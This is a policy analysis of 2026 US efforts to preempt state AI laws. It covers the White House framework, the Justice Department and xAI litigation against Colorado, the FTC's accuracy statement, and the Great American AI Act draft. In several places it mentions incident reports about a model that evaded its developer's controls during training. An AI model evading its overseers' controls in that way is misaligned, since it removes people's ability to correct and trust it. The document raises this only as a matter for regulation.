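- Congress would set up regulatory sandboxes and open federal datasets to AI developers. It would rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards and create no new rulemaking body for AI.
- Existing education and job-training programs would add AI skills, and the government would study how AI changes the tasks that workers do.

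Nearly all the new duties for AI companies are in the first group. For frontier models, the White House asks only that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand what the models can do, and that they plan how to deal with any concerns, partly by consulting developers. Developers would not have to test a model, publish a safety plan or report an incident.

This goes further than Kratsios's January objection to regulating "hypothetical harms", which would not rule out reports of real incidents. The White House also didn't mention the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Obernolte had asked Kratsios about writing into law.

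### What the states would lose

The main recommendation on preemption is that Congress should displace "state AI laws that impose undue burdens" and create "a minimally burdensome national standard". The White House defines neither phrase, but it does name three things that states should not do:

- regulate AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security
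- "unduly burden" people's use of AI for an activity that would be lawful without AI
- penalize AI developers when someone else breaks the law using their models.

The first limit is the broadest because it applies no matter how light the burden is. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both regulate how developers manage the risks of their most capable models, so both would presumably be preempted. A state that requires AI incidents to be reported within 15 days could no longer require a report about a model that evaded its developer's controls during training, and no federal agency would receive one instead. The limit could also affect laws in Republican states. Texas's HB 149 regulates development by forbidding companies to build an AI system in order to encourage suicide, a rule few people would object to.

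The White House does not say where development ends and use begins. Kratsios had told McBride in January that most businesses would use smaller models adapted to their own data. A hospital that retrains a model on its patient records is arguably both developing AI and using it. If Congress counted the retraining as development, the state could not regulate that retraining, even though it licenses the hospital's doctors.

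Colorado's rules on automated decisions show how the second limit might work. An employer may rank job applicants by hand without explaining the ranking. Under the law that Polis signed two months after the framework came out, an employer that ranks them with software must give rejected applicants an explanation. The law thus burdens the use of AI for something that is lawful without it, and the remaining question is whether the burden is "undue". Blackburn and Cruz used the same word to limit the exemptions in their failed 2025 deal. In the framework, it would help determine how far the override reaches, and unless Congress defined it, courts would have to do so one state law at a time.

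The third limit conflicts with one of the White House's exemptions. If a criminal used a voice-cloning model to impersonate a woman's grandson and ask her for money, her state could still prosecute the criminal for fraud. It might also want to fine the developer under its general consumer protection law for selling the tool without safeguards. The White House says that states should keep the power to enforce such laws against AI developers but should not penalize developers for a third party's crime, and it doesn't say which principle takes precedence.

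The state would have a stronger case if the developer had done something wrong itself, such as falsely advertising that the model could not clone voices. The same is true if a chatbot encouraged a user's suicide, because no third party is involved. The 36 attorneys general who wrote to Congress in November had described both scams and dangerous chatbots. The framework would leave them freer to act against developers over dangerous chatbots than over scams.

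Congress cannot give orders to states, so it would have to write these limits into a statute as rights that developers and users can enforce.

### How the exemptions changed

Kratsios had named three exemptions in January, all taken from the December 2025 order. In March, the White House kept the same subjects but changed the terms, and also exempted general laws on fraud and consumer protection.

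| Subject | What Kratsios said states would keep | What the White House recommended in March | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Child safety | Laws on child safety protections | "Generally applicable" laws protecting children, including bans on sexual abuse material made with AI | Probably narrower |
| AI infrastructure | Laws on AI computing and data infrastructure | Zoning laws that determine where the infrastructure goes | Narrower |
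| The state's own use of AI | Laws on buying and using AI | The same, with policing and public education as examples | Little or none |
| Fraud and consumer protection | Not mentioned | Laws that apply to everyone | New |

The most important change is to the child safety exemption. A state law requiring chatbots to check their users' ages would have fit the exemption Kratsios described. The March exemption may not cover such a law, because it applies only to AI and so is not generally applicable in the usual sense.

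The wording is somewhat ambiguous. The White House would protect general laws "including particular laws to protect children, prevent fraud, and protect consumers", and "particular" could mean laws written specifically for those purposes. Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework as Congress Weighs Competing Legislative* lists child safety and consumer protection laws alongside laws of general applicability, as if each were separately exempt. The recommendations on children support the narrower reading, because there the White House asks Congress to spare only states' "generally applicable" laws. If that reading is right, the White House withdrew part of a promise that Kratsios had made to Congress twice in one morning.

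The infrastructure exemption also shrank. A county could still refuse a site for a data center through zoning, but a state limit on data centers' water use is not a zoning law and would survive only if it also applied to other large users. The White House offered federal protection against higher electricity bills but did not mention water, which had also worried DeSantis.

It also did not recommend the exemption for state laws on a person's voice or likeness that Blackburn had won from Cruz in 2025. Tennessee would have to rely on the exemption for general laws or on any federal protection Congress passed, which the recommendations asked it only to "consider".

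### The questions from January

The framework answered some of the questions that members had put to Kratsios, but none completely.

| Question in January | Answer in March | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What would the national standard cover? | All AI development, some state burdens on the use of AI, and penalties on developers for what others do | Answered in part, since "development" and "undue" have no definition |
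| Which state laws would be exempt? | General laws, zoning and the state's own use of AI | Answered in part, since the status of child-safety laws written for AI is unclear |
| Where is the line between federal and state authority? | Development is federal, and enforcing general laws belongs to the states | Answered in part, since both could claim rules written for the use of AI |
| Which federal duties would replace state rules? | Duties for services that children are likely to use | Answered in part, with nothing comparable for frontier developers |
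| When would this happen? | No date | Left open |
| What makes a state law "onerous"? | It imposes "undue burdens" | Left open, since one undefined term replaces another |
| What is a "truthful output"? | The term does not appear | Left open |

Obernolte got the most from the recommendations, because he had asked which areas of AI regulation should be federal and the White House gave him a principle he could put into a bill. The principle is clearest for frontier developers, since nearly all the rules that bind them concern development. It gives much less guidance on chatbots and hiring software, the subjects of two of the four state laws Beyer had listed.

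The White House said in its press release *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026) that it would work with Congress "in the coming months" on a bill for Trump to sign. This was no more exact than the timing Kratsios had given in January, when he spoke of "weeks and months".

More seriously, the White House also did not say whether state laws should lapse when Congress passes the statute or only when the federal rules that replace them take effect. If an agency needed 18 months to write the rules on age checks, a state might have to stop enforcing its own at the start of that period. Lofgren had objected in January to stopping the states while Congress did nothing. Congress could meet her objection for children's services by choosing the later date, but not for frontier development, because the White House proposed no federal safety rules in that area. There,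 its plan resembles the moratorium that the Senate removed in 2025, except that it would not expire after ten years.

Obernolte had set a similar test in February, saying Congress should pass preemption and federal regulation "at the same time in the same piece of legislation". Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026) also quotes him calling the 2025 moratorium "a messaging amendment". He said its supporters had never expected it to get out of the Energy and Commerce Committee, and that he was "flabbergasted" when it passed the House. His account makes the House's one-vote margin even weaker evidence of support for a moratorium, although he was speaking after the moratorium had failed and had reason to play it down.

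In February, Obernolte praised the order's exemptions and hoped they would give people "some comfort" that states would keep a role. In March, the White House narrowed two of those exemptions. The discussion draft that he and Trahan published in June added federal duties that the White House had left out. A statement in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, published by Obernolte's office, calls the draft a step toward "greater transparency and accountability for advanced AI systems".

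### Reactions in Congress and the states

Republican leaders in the House endorsed the framework within hours. In the House Judiciary Committee's *Jordan, Scalise, Johnson, Guthrie, Babin* (2026), Speaker Mike Johnson, Scalise and the chairmen of the Energy and Commerce, Science, and Judiciary committees promised to act on it. The first two committees already shared the subject, and Judiciary probably has a claim of its own because the White House had added copyright and antitrust to the package. A bill that followed all seven groups of recommendations would therefore have to satisfy at least three chairmen.

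Julie Fedorchak, a North Dakota Republican on the Energy and Commerce Committee, said the framework "strikes the right balance" between competitiveness and online safety (Office of Rep. Julie Fedorchak, *Fedorchak applauds White House AI framework*, 2026).

Two days before the White House released its recommendations, Blackburn published a 291-page draft that would legally require AI developers to take care to prevent harm, as DHInsights reported. Her draft would also displace far fewer state laws than the White House's recommendations. Blackburn, the most prominent Republican opponent of the 2025 moratorium, thus accepted the idea of a national law but disagreed with the White House about what it should contain.

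Beyer, who had offered in January to help Kratsios write a framework, now led the GUARDRAILS Act, a bill to repeal the December order. His office's *Beyer, Matsui, Lieu, Jacobs, McClain Delaney Introduce Legislation to Repeal White House* names four other Democrats as sponsors, including Ted Lieu, Obernolte's former partner on the House task force. Beyer said the White House wanted to "kill state AI laws without setting even minimally acceptable federal guardrails", according to MeriTalk. That is too strong for the recommendations on children but fair on frontier developers. It also fits his demand in January for a "meaningful" national framework.

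Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey was one Democrat who did not reject the framework outright. He welcomed its provisions on child safety and energy costs but called it "a half-measure" in *STATEMENT* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026). He complained that it broadly blocked state laws while lacking consumer protections on the safety of AI models and agents. Republicans need Democrats like Gottheimer to reach 60 votes in the Senate, and his complaint suggests that their demands would include the duties on developers that the White House had avoided.

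Technology companies liked the framework partly because it lacked those duties. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that the industry praised the plan to override state laws on developer liability and the advice against a new federal regulator. The article also says the framework "would shield developers from lawsuits", which is broader than the framework's text. The White House would stop states from penalizing developers for other people's crimes, and it is unclear whether "penalize" covers private suits for damages.

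Supporters and critics disagreed even about how definite the document was. R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* credits Trump with giving Congress "clear instructions" on preemption. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America called the framework "light on substance". In *Quick React*, Winters (2026) found its proposals on scams and children's data encouraging but outweighed by its position on preemption. R Street is right that the goal is clear, and so is the ban on state regulation of AI development. But an instruction to displace "undue burdens" leaves Congress to settle most of what it was already arguing about.

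The privacy group EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems" on the day of its release, Broadband Breakfast reported. Newsom's spokesperson, Marissa Saldivar, said Trump was "trying to gut laws in California that keep our residents safe", according to the Daily Herald. California had the most to lose because SB 53 was already in force and the White House offered nothing to replace it.

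Gibson Dunn's *Toward a National AI Policy?* describes the first responses in Congress as largely along party lines. This was a change from 2025, when Republican governors and senators had led much of the opposition to preemption. The framework may have won some of them over with its proposals on children and electricity bills. A set of principles is also easier to welcome than a bill that names a state's laws. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) predicted that the plan would run into the disputes that had stalled Congress for years, over how to protect children online and whether to preempt state laws.

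Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, reported that by June the White House was negotiating to block state AI laws in exchange for three federal measures: the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act on AI copies of people's voices and likenesses, and age verification. Free speech groups objected.

The March framework had already asked for age checks and suggested a law on likenesses, but the White House was now offering to help pass particular bills. The offer suited Blackburn, who had asked for the Kids Online Safety Act when she abandoned her deal with Cruz. It did less for members whose states regulate frontier developers or hiring software, because none of the three measures would replace those rules.

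## Lawsuits, funding conditions and agency action against state laws in 2026

While the White House sought votes in Congress, federal agencies had instructions to follow from the December 2025 order. Lofgren had called the order unconstitutional, and Beyer had asked what gave the executive branch power to overrule state legislatures. An order cannot overrule them by itself, so the answer to both lawmakers depends on what agencies can lawfully do with each of the order's tools. By December 2026, the agencies had barely used most of those tools.

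| Tool | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Justice Department task force | 10 January | Created on 9 January; the department joined a company's suit against Colorado in April |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" laws | 11 March | Apparently unpublished |
| Notice on BEAD money | 11 March | Apparently unpublished |
| Federal Communications Commission proceeding | 90 days after the list | Deadline apparently not yet running |
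| Federal Trade Commission policy statement | 11 March | Proposed on 1 July, not final |

In June, Washington Legal Foundation (2026) noted that only the Justice Department had met its deadline and that Commerce had published neither the list nor the broadband notice. Neither seems to have been published by 29 November, when Broadband Breakfast described the year's main attempts to override state AI laws as "an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement".

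### The Justice Department joins xAI's suit

Justice Department lawsuits are the easiest of the federal measures to defend, because a judge decides whether the state law is valid. The department set up its AI Litigation Task Force in an internal memo, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*. The task force's first opportunity to act came from a private company.

On 9 April xAI, the developer of Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, over the state's 2024 AI Act, which was due to take effect on 30 June. The Justice Department asked to join on 24 April, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico agreed the same day. He reasoned that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the federal government join any equal protection case that the U.S. attorney general certifies as being of general public importance, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's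 *xAI v. Weiser*.

The government's argument was narrower than xAI's. The Justice Department (2026) said in its press release that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection in two ways.

One way was by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in results between groups. Suppose hiring software recommends 30% of the men who apply and 20% of the women. An employer that fears liability might lower the passing score for women until the gap closes, which would treat applicants differently because of their sex. The government said in its complaint that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

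This is a serious argument, and Justice Antonin Scalia raised a version of it in 2009. But it would also endanger federal law. Since 1971 the Supreme Court has read the federal ban on job discrimination to cover practices that disadvantage a group without a good business reason, even if nobody intended the result, and Congress wrote that rule into the statute in 1991. A court that accepted the government's argument would have to explain why Colorado may not adopt a similar rule.

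The department's other objection was to an exemption that its press release described as a carveout for "discriminatory algorithms designed to advance 'diversity'". The clause, as xAI quotes it in its complaint, covers only "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool" for that purpose. An employer that advertises jobs at more colleges expands its applicant pool, but one that marks down applicants because of their race does not. The exemption may still be unlawful in some uses, but it is narrower than the department described.

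Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the press release did not mention the task force and that the government's complaint did not mention effects on other states. The administration therefore left out the interstate commerce theory, which Trump had put first in his instructions to the task force. The government may have preferred the claim that gave it an automatic right to join. It may also have shared Bullock's view that the commerce theory is weak.

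Joining xAI's suit in the Colorado case appears to be the department's only court action against a state AI law in 2026. The Associated Press wrote in June, in the report ABC News published, that the White House had given no sign of having gone to court over a state's AI law. That overlooked the Colorado case, although the department had joined the suit and not started it.

### xAI's arguments about speech and commerce

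xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) contains the broader case against state AI laws. Two of its six claims concern free speech and two concern interstate commerce. The others are that the act was too vague and that it denied equal protection.

xAI's first speech claim is that Grok's answers are the company's own expression, so making it change them to avoid "algorithmic discrimination" forces it to promote Colorado's opinions about race. Colorado could reply that the act applied only when someone used AI in a decision about a job, a loan or another important matter, and that states have long banned discrimination in such decisions. xAI answers that the act reached "any content" used as a basis for the decision. A judge who used AI to list applicants' names, law schools and grades in a spreadsheet would be using a covered system, though the list would add no bias.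 That is a fair criticism of the definition, but a court could read it narrowly.

xAI's claim about disclosure matters more to other states. Colorado's 2024 act would have made developers describe how they tested for bias and what they did about it. xAI says this would force it to take sides in a political and scientific dispute, and that Colorado could test the models itself. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also depend on disclosure. A court could accept xAI's claim and still uphold them, because a report that a model escaped its developer's controls is closer to a plain statement of fact than an assessment of "algorithmic discrimination" is. But SB 53 would not be entirely safe, because xAI relies partly on a 2024 decision by the federal appeals court that covers California, which ruled against requiring social media companies to report how they moderate content.

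Such a ruling would help the White House less than it might seem, because the First Amendment limits Congress as well as the states. If Colorado cannot make a developer publish its safety practices, a national standard with the same requirement would face the same objection.

xAI's best point on commerce is that the act protected Colorado residents wherever they were. If a Coloradan visited a clinic in another state and the clinic used Grok in deciding on treatment, xAI could be liable in Colorado for something that took place entirely elsewhere. This illustrates Trump's complaint in the order that state laws reach beyond state borders, for which he gave no example.

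Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by the venture capital firm a16z, that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders. They add that inaction by Congress does not entitle states to fill the gap with sweeping laws. This is close to Obernolte's two lanes, except that he wanted Congress to set the boundary and their theory relies on judges to do it.

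The Supreme Court's 2023 pork decision makes the theory hard to use. The rule against regulating other states now mainly covers people with no connection to the state regulating them. xAI has no office in Colorado, but its complaint says it has business customers and "many registered users" there. A judge could also block the act's effect on the out-of-state clinic and leave the act in force for decisions made in Denver.

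xAI's last commerce claim is that the act's burden on interstate trade clearly outweighed its local benefits. The company says it would have to change Grok nationwide, and perhaps retrain it, to satisfy one state. For the wider harm to the economy it quotes Trump's order and the White House's announcement of the March 2026 framework. Those documents state the administration's opinion, with no figures for what Colorado's act would cost, and two weeks later the administration joined the case on xAI's side.

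xAI also argues that the act's benefits were small because federal laws "already prohibit discriminatory outcomes" in the areas it covered. This argument is in tension with the Justice Department's position. If Congress may forbid discriminatory outcomes, it is harder to argue that the Constitution stops Colorado from trying to prevent them.

### The pause in Colorado and a refusal in Minnesota

No judge has considered these arguments. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung suspended the case on 27 April at the parties' joint request. Weiser may not enforce the 2024 act, or any replacement passed in the same legislative session, until the court rules on a request from xAI for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. xAI must make that request within 28 days after the state adopts its final rules.

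Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that the passage of new legislation would also start the 28-day period. If so, xAI had to act by 11 June, four weeks after Polis signed the replacement law. The order in the docket mentions only the adoption of rules. The docket, last updated on 16 November, shows no new request from xAI. The attorney general scheduled a hearing on the draft rules for 26 October, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026).

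The agreement could weaken the new law even if Colorado eventually wins. It covers violations up to 14 days after the court's ruling, and as written it is not limited to xAI. If Weiser's office adopted final rules on 15 December, xAI would have until 12 January to file its request, and the judge might rule on 1 March. An employer that gave rejected applicants no explanation in January or February would have broken a law in force since 1 January, but the attorney general, the only official who can enforce it, could not act on those violations.

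xAI also sued Minnesota, this time without the Justice Department. Minnesota had banned AI tools that add realistic intimate body parts to pictures of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. The company argued that the ban restricted too much lawful speech. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, it sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect and almost three months after the governor signed it.

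The court refused an emergency order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September, and xAI appealed the same day. The court relied mainly on xAI's delay and the lack of irreparable harm, and did not discuss whether the company was likely to win the case. Minnesota can fine companies during the appeal, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). The state's win provides little evidence about whether the ban is constitutional, and even less about laws on hiring software or frontier models.

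### The missing list and the broadband money

Trump meant both the task force and the broadband condition to rely on the Commerce Department's list. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* describes Commerce identifying laws and then referring them to the Justice Department, but in Colorado the Justice Department acted without the list.

A letter to Commerce on the website of Rep. Gabe Evans's office backed the evaluation for the list and argued that existing general laws protect consumers from many AI risks. Evans is a Republican from Colorado, the state most likely to be on the list.

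Commerce has not publicly explained the delay. One possible reason is that a list naming only Democratic states would look partisan, while one that included Utah or Texas would anger Republicans whose votes the White House needed. The delay may also have done the administration little harm. MultiState found that the threat alone had been enough in Virginia, and a state would find it hard to sue over a condition that nobody has yet imposed.

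Lofgren's constitutional objection is strongest against the order's funding condition. If Congress's formula gives a state $500 million for broadband and the state needs $300 million to build its networks, the order concerns the other $200 million. Congress may attach conditions to such money, but the Supreme Court requires it to state them clearly enough that a state knows what it is agreeing to. The conditions must also relate to the grant's purpose and leave the state a real choice. In 1987 the Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. In 2012 it stopped Congress from threatening all the Medicaid funding of states that refused to expand the program.

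Congress created BEAD in 2021 to expand internet access, and the statute does not make state AI laws a ground for losing the money. A state that joined the program then could not have known that a chatbot law might later cost it $200 million. The order has Commerce argue that a patchwork of AI laws threatens broadband networks and the applications that run on them. The connection is loose, since it is hard to see how New York's requirement that chatbot operators remind users they are talking to a machine would slow construction of a rural network.

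The administration's best argument is that Congress gave the agency discretion over some uses of BEAD money, including money left after construction. It can also argue that the order goes only as far as federal law allows, and the narrow court review that Congress wrote into the program would help its case. States could cite the Senate's 99-to-1 vote in 2025 to remove a similar condition. Courts are wary of reading much into failed bills, but the vote at least makes it hard to argue that Congress wanted the condition.

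By June, the Associated Press had found no sign that the administration had withheld money from any state over an AI law, under BEAD or any other program, so all this remains untested. If Commerce had published its notice, a state that lost money could have sued over Lofgren's point, and the government might well have lost.

### The Federal Communications Commission

Without the Commerce list, the commission does not have to begin its proceeding on a national disclosure standard. Several state attorneys general and the privacy group EPIC had already filed comments on state AI laws in December 2025, in another commission proceeding about obstacles to building wired networks.

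The commission would have its best case if a state AI law stopped a phone company from using software to route calls or repair lines. It could then argue that the law interfered with communications service, which Congress did put it in charge of. That argument would justify overriding the law as it applied to the phone company, but not setting a disclosure standard for every developer of a large AI model.

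The commission has lost in court even on a subject closer to its usual work. During the Obama administration, it tried to override Tennessee and North Carolina laws that restricted city-owned broadband networks, but an appeals court overturned its decision in 2016, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation*. The commission is therefore unlikely to have the power to override state rules on AI safety reports.

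### The Federal Trade Commission's deception theory

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) came closest to claiming that federal law already overrides a state's AI law. On 1 July it voted 2-0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The FTC (2026) said in its announcement that Colorado's AI Act appeared to coerce companies into changing their models' output, and that federal regulation "impliedly preempted" such a law wherever the two conflicted.

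The theory has a sound starting point, because Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive business practices and a company can deceive people about what its software is for. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) explains that the commission is concerned with companies that deliberately steer a model toward an aim users don't know about. The commission does not treat ordinary "hallucinations", the mistakes that language models make for technical reasons, as deceptive in themselves. Sayyed (2026) shares the concern about hidden aims in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, published by the think tank TechFreedom. He argues that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know when its designers have given it materially different objectives from those they would expect, though he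 thinks other parts of the proposal depart from the FTC's usual analysis.

A finding of deception does not easily lead to preemption of a state law. Suppose a company sells software that it says ranks job applicants by expected performance. To comply with a state law, it adds five points to the scores of one group and does not tell the employers who buy the software. The FTC could reasonably call that deceptive. But if the company tells its customers about the five points, it has obeyed the state law and deceived nobody. In its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the commission accepts that truthful statements about a model's aims may avert the deception.

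If a company can satisfy both laws by being open, the laws conflict only in unusual cases, such as when a state requires a company to adjust the scores and forbids it to say so. Colorado's 2024 act, by contrast, would have required developers to tell the businesses using their systems what they had done to reduce discrimination, one of the disclosures xAI sued to avoid.

Colorado was also an odd example because Polis had signed the replacement law seven weeks before the FTC published its proposal. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that the proposal focused on rules the state had already repealed. The FTC knew of the change, because its statement refers to the "recently revised" act. But a company can give the notices and explanations that the new law requires without changing its model's output.

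EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) urged the FTC to withdraw the policy statement. EPIC argued that obeying a state consumer protection law is not deceptive, and that companies are more likely to deceive people by ignoring such laws. It also said that the FTC cannot preempt state law with a policy statement and that only Congress can decide to displace state AI laws.

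EPIC is right that the statement has no such force, but the FTC does not quite claim that it does. The commission argues that the FTC Act, which Congress passed, already overrides any state law that conflicts with it. EPIC's better argument is that no conflict exists. A court would decide that for itself, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of a statute.

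Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected on free speech grounds in a joint comment. They argue that the statement would make the FTC the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that its vagueness would let officials put improper pressure on developers (EFF, 2026). Foushee had asked Kratsios in January who would determine the truth and how. The FTC's answer relies partly on what users reasonably expect, which is easier to apply to a product with a specific advertised purpose than to a general chatbot asked about a political dispute.

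The proposal could influence companies even if it never becomes final. An employer that uses hiring software might see a small risk of a federal case if it adjusts the results to satisfy a state, and a small risk of a state case if it doesn't. EPIC worries that some will respond to this uncertainty by ignoring the state law. Moriarty (2026) shows in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the statement missed the order's 90-day deadline by almost four months. It was still a proposal at the end of November.

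### What courts changed and what legislatures changed

As of early December 2026, no court had ruled on the merits of the Justice Department's case, the FTC's theory or the order's funding threat. A court ordered the pause in Colorado, but Weiser agreed to it, and the judge did not find that the law was invalid. In Minnesota, the court left the state's law in force.

Colorado's legislature made the year's major change when it repealed the state's 2024 act. The suits probably added urgency to a rewrite that the state's leaders already wanted. Bloomberg Government reported that Polis had released proposed language in March, before either suit, and xAI quotes Weiser calling the act "really problematic" in August 2025. But according to xAI's complaint, nobody had introduced a bill to amend the act by 9 April. Polis signed the replacement 35 days after xAI sued and 20 days after the Justice Department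 joined.

Virginia backed down over the broadband money, which is better evidence that federal pressure worked, but Illinois added duties for frontier developers under the same threat.

Colorado can restore its risk assessments in a later session, and Virginia can take up its bills again, because neither state has lost a court case that would prevent it. The administration therefore also has no precedent to use against California or New York. Its defenders can fairly say that asking courts to judge state laws is the proper course when Congress has not acted, but its critics can reply that it has mostly relied on threats that have not yet come before a court.

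## The bills drafted in Congress before the November 2026 elections

In January, Obernolte had described a federal lane and a state lane for AI regulation without saying where the boundary between them was. On 4 June he and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, that set the boundary roughly at the release of a model. Under the draft, only the federal government could regulate how companies build and test AI models for three years, while states could still regulate how people and businesses use them.

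Blackburn's March draft, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* calls the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, relied on a duty of care instead. A duty of care is more open-ended than a duty to publish a safety plan, because a company can follow its plan fully and still be careless. It also leaves a company less sure in advance whether its conduct will comply.

Obernolte wanted a Democrat to join him on the bill. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Obernolte tried for months to find one who would accept preemption before he persuaded Trahan. Trahan wrote that she decided to support the bill because of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities that Anthropic had announced in April. Two more Democrats, Suhas Subramanyam and Scott Peters of California, and two Republicans, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin of Indiana, joined them in releasing the draft.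 Franklin and Subramanyam had both questioned Kratsios in January.

### What the June draft required of developers

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists a dozen bipartisan bills that the draft incorporated. One was McBride's bill on documenting AI models, which Kratsios had described as something to look at. The draft would also write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law, as Obernolte had suggested at the hearing, and authorize $100 million a year for it. The center's current budget is $15 million, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

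The main duties would fall on companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as California's:

- Developers with more than $50 million in annual revenue would publish a report on each new model by the time they release it, covering its intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. They would report critical safety incidents to the center within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were at imminent risk.
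- Developers with more than $500 million would also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only inside the company.
- The same large developers would hire a federally licensed auditor, which the draft calls an independent verification organization, to report on them twice a year.

Illinois's auditors will check only whether a company follows its own policies, but the auditors in this draft would also judge whether the policies are good enough. Under the definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a company's precautions are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both.

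Suppose an auditor thinks a model has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. If the auditor multiplies the two, the expected loss is $1 billion, and the model passes as long as its expected benefits are worth more than that. Nobody can reliably estimate either the expected loss or the expected benefits, and the people who would suffer the disaster may not be the ones who benefit.

Bullock, who researches severe risks from advanced AI, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier models introduced so far. One reason is that it would let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for safety plans, which California can't do. Bullock notes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a plan that describes its precautions only in cursory, general terms.

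The draft had weak points too. A developer that hired an auditor and opened its records might not have to act on the auditor's recommendations. The draft would protect employees from retaliation only if they reported a violation of federal law, and Bullock points out that a dangerous project may be legal. Trahan's office indicated that it might fix both problems.

### Where development ends and use begins

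Section 121 of the draft would bar states from keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development covers what a developer does before making the model available, including choosing training objectives, training the model, fine-tuning it (training it further, usually for a narrower purpose), testing it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still enforce laws that apply to everyone and any law on activities "upon or after" a model's deployment, and people could still sue under state common law.

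News reports and law firms disagreed about whether section 121 would override the laws on frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois. DLA Piper thought it could. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the draft would not override several state measures, including Illinois's SB 315.

The draft's text supports DLA Piper's reading because it defines development to include testing models and deciding when to release them. A state regulates both activities when it makes a developer publish and follow a plan for them. The Examiner was probably right about the other laws on its list, which dealt with subjects such as chatbots, fake pornography and AI in advertising.

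The sponsors' vocabulary may have caused some of the confusion. In a Q&A, Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws and "preempt" California's training-data law and part of its law on watermarking AI-generated content. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the bill draws no such distinction. "Federalization" is in the title of section 121, and "preemption" is the heading of its operative clause. The state laws would stop operating in either case, but the terms do describe different policies, since Congress would replace the frontier laws with similar federal duties and the training-data law with nothing comparable for small developers.

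Incident reports are a harder case. If a model evaded its developer's controls during training, California's 15-day rule would concern development and be preempted. But if hackers stole a model that was already on sale, California could argue that its rule covered an event after deployment, which section 121 leaves to the states. The sponsors evidently wanted one federal reporting system, but the draft might have led to a federal report for every incident and an additional state report for some.

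Rules for chatbots raise the opposite problem, because a law about use can force a change in development. Suppose a state bans companies from offering children a chatbot that encourages self-harm. A company might comply by adding a filter to the finished product, and the state would then have regulated only how the chatbot is offered. But if the only reliable way to comply is to retrain the model, the company could argue that the state is regulating its training.

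Bullock expects courts to look at a law's effect as well as its wording. In the 2012 slaughterhouse case, California had banned the sale of certain meat, and the Supreme Court held that the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. A company could use the same argument against a sales rule for chatbots. Bullock also notes that the phrase "specifically regulating" is new to preemption law, so no precedent settles how far it reaches. The CAN-SPAM Act displaced state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email, a narrower test that depends on a law's wording.

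On this reading, the draft would apply well beyond frontier developers. Bullock thinks it would almost certainly displace Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, although Texas could still use its general criminal laws. Houchin had said the draft preserved states' ability to protect children. That is mostly true of rules on what companies offer to children, but less so of rules on how companies build their AI.

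Bullock puts Colorado's SB 189 in the same group. That seems too sweeping, at least for the requirement that employers notify job applicants. Employers give this notice when they use the software, long after the developer has released it, so the exemption for use should protect the requirement.

### Why critics called it a federal ceiling

The bar on state laws and the federal duties on transparency and audits would both expire after three years. Trahan's office said the deadline would force Congress to stay engaged. It would also give developers a reason to support renewal, because otherwise they would face state rules again. Critics worried more about what states could not do in the meantime. Bullock thought losing the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029 would be worse than losing the existing ones, because the dangers of AI would probably become more obvious in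 those years.

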